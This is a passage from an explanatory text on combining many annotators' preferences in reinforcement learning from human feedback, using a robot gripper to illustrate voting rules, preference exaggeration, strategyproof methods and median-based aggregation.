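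Voting includes everyone affected. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could vote on a set of trained policies, but note that this takes time and has the usual problems of voting systems. For example, under simple majority voting, nine factory operators could outvote one engineer and ignore wear. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) estimates each annotator's weights on a small set of shared rewards and then applies a formal voting rule, but notes that no rule has every desirable property.

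Even without an explicit vote, pooling everyone's labels ranks options by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* adds that the trained model's behaviour also depends on how likely each option was before training. An explicit voting rule at least lets people see how the decision was made and object to it.

### Annotators who misreport their preferences

Annotators who know that their labels affect the robot's behaviour may exaggerate their preferences. Even an annotator who judges only one criterion can do this by answering more consistently, which produces larger learned rewards. If the operators preferred X 99% of the time instead of 88%, their learned reward gap would rise from 2 to 4.6. Normalization would remove most of this advantage if they exaggerated every gap equally.

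*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to get a policy they like better. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. One of the paper's examples can be applied to a robot that works either in a balanced way, with speed 0.5 and gentleness 0.5, or in a rough way, with speed 0.75 and gentleness 0. An operator values only speed, and an engineer values only gentleness.

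| Operator's report | Total for balanced | Total for rough | Choice | Operator's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: values speed only | 1.0 | 0.75 | Balanced | 0.5 |
| False: also dislikes gentleness | 0.5 | 0.75 | Rough | 0.75 |

The operator can get the rough policy by pretending to dislike gentleness, which reduces the engineer's value from 0.5 to 0. The paper shows that an existing max-min method can also be manipulated. When a policy is chosen by total value, a single annotator can, in the worst case, make it almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

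Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable total value. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same annotator or always choose between the same two options. Either can lead to a poor result. With ten annotators, for instance, the method might follow the one who disagrees with the other nine.

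Their alternative leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It estimates each annotator's weights on known features, such as speed and gentleness, and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five people's weights on gentleness are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the last person reports 10, the average jumps from 0.34 to 2.14, but the median stays at 0.2. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method picks the policy with the best worst case across all sets of weights consistent with the labels. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator provides more labels, as long as those labels cover the range of possible policies.

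The guarantee requires that the policy can combine any level of one feature with any level of another. The gripper faces a trade-off between speed and wear, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The median also works against rare expertise. If four operators can't see wear and give it no weight, the median weight on wear is zero, no matter what the one engineer reports. A project could guard against exaggeration about wear by taking the median among several engineers. With only one engineer, though, the median is that engineer's report.
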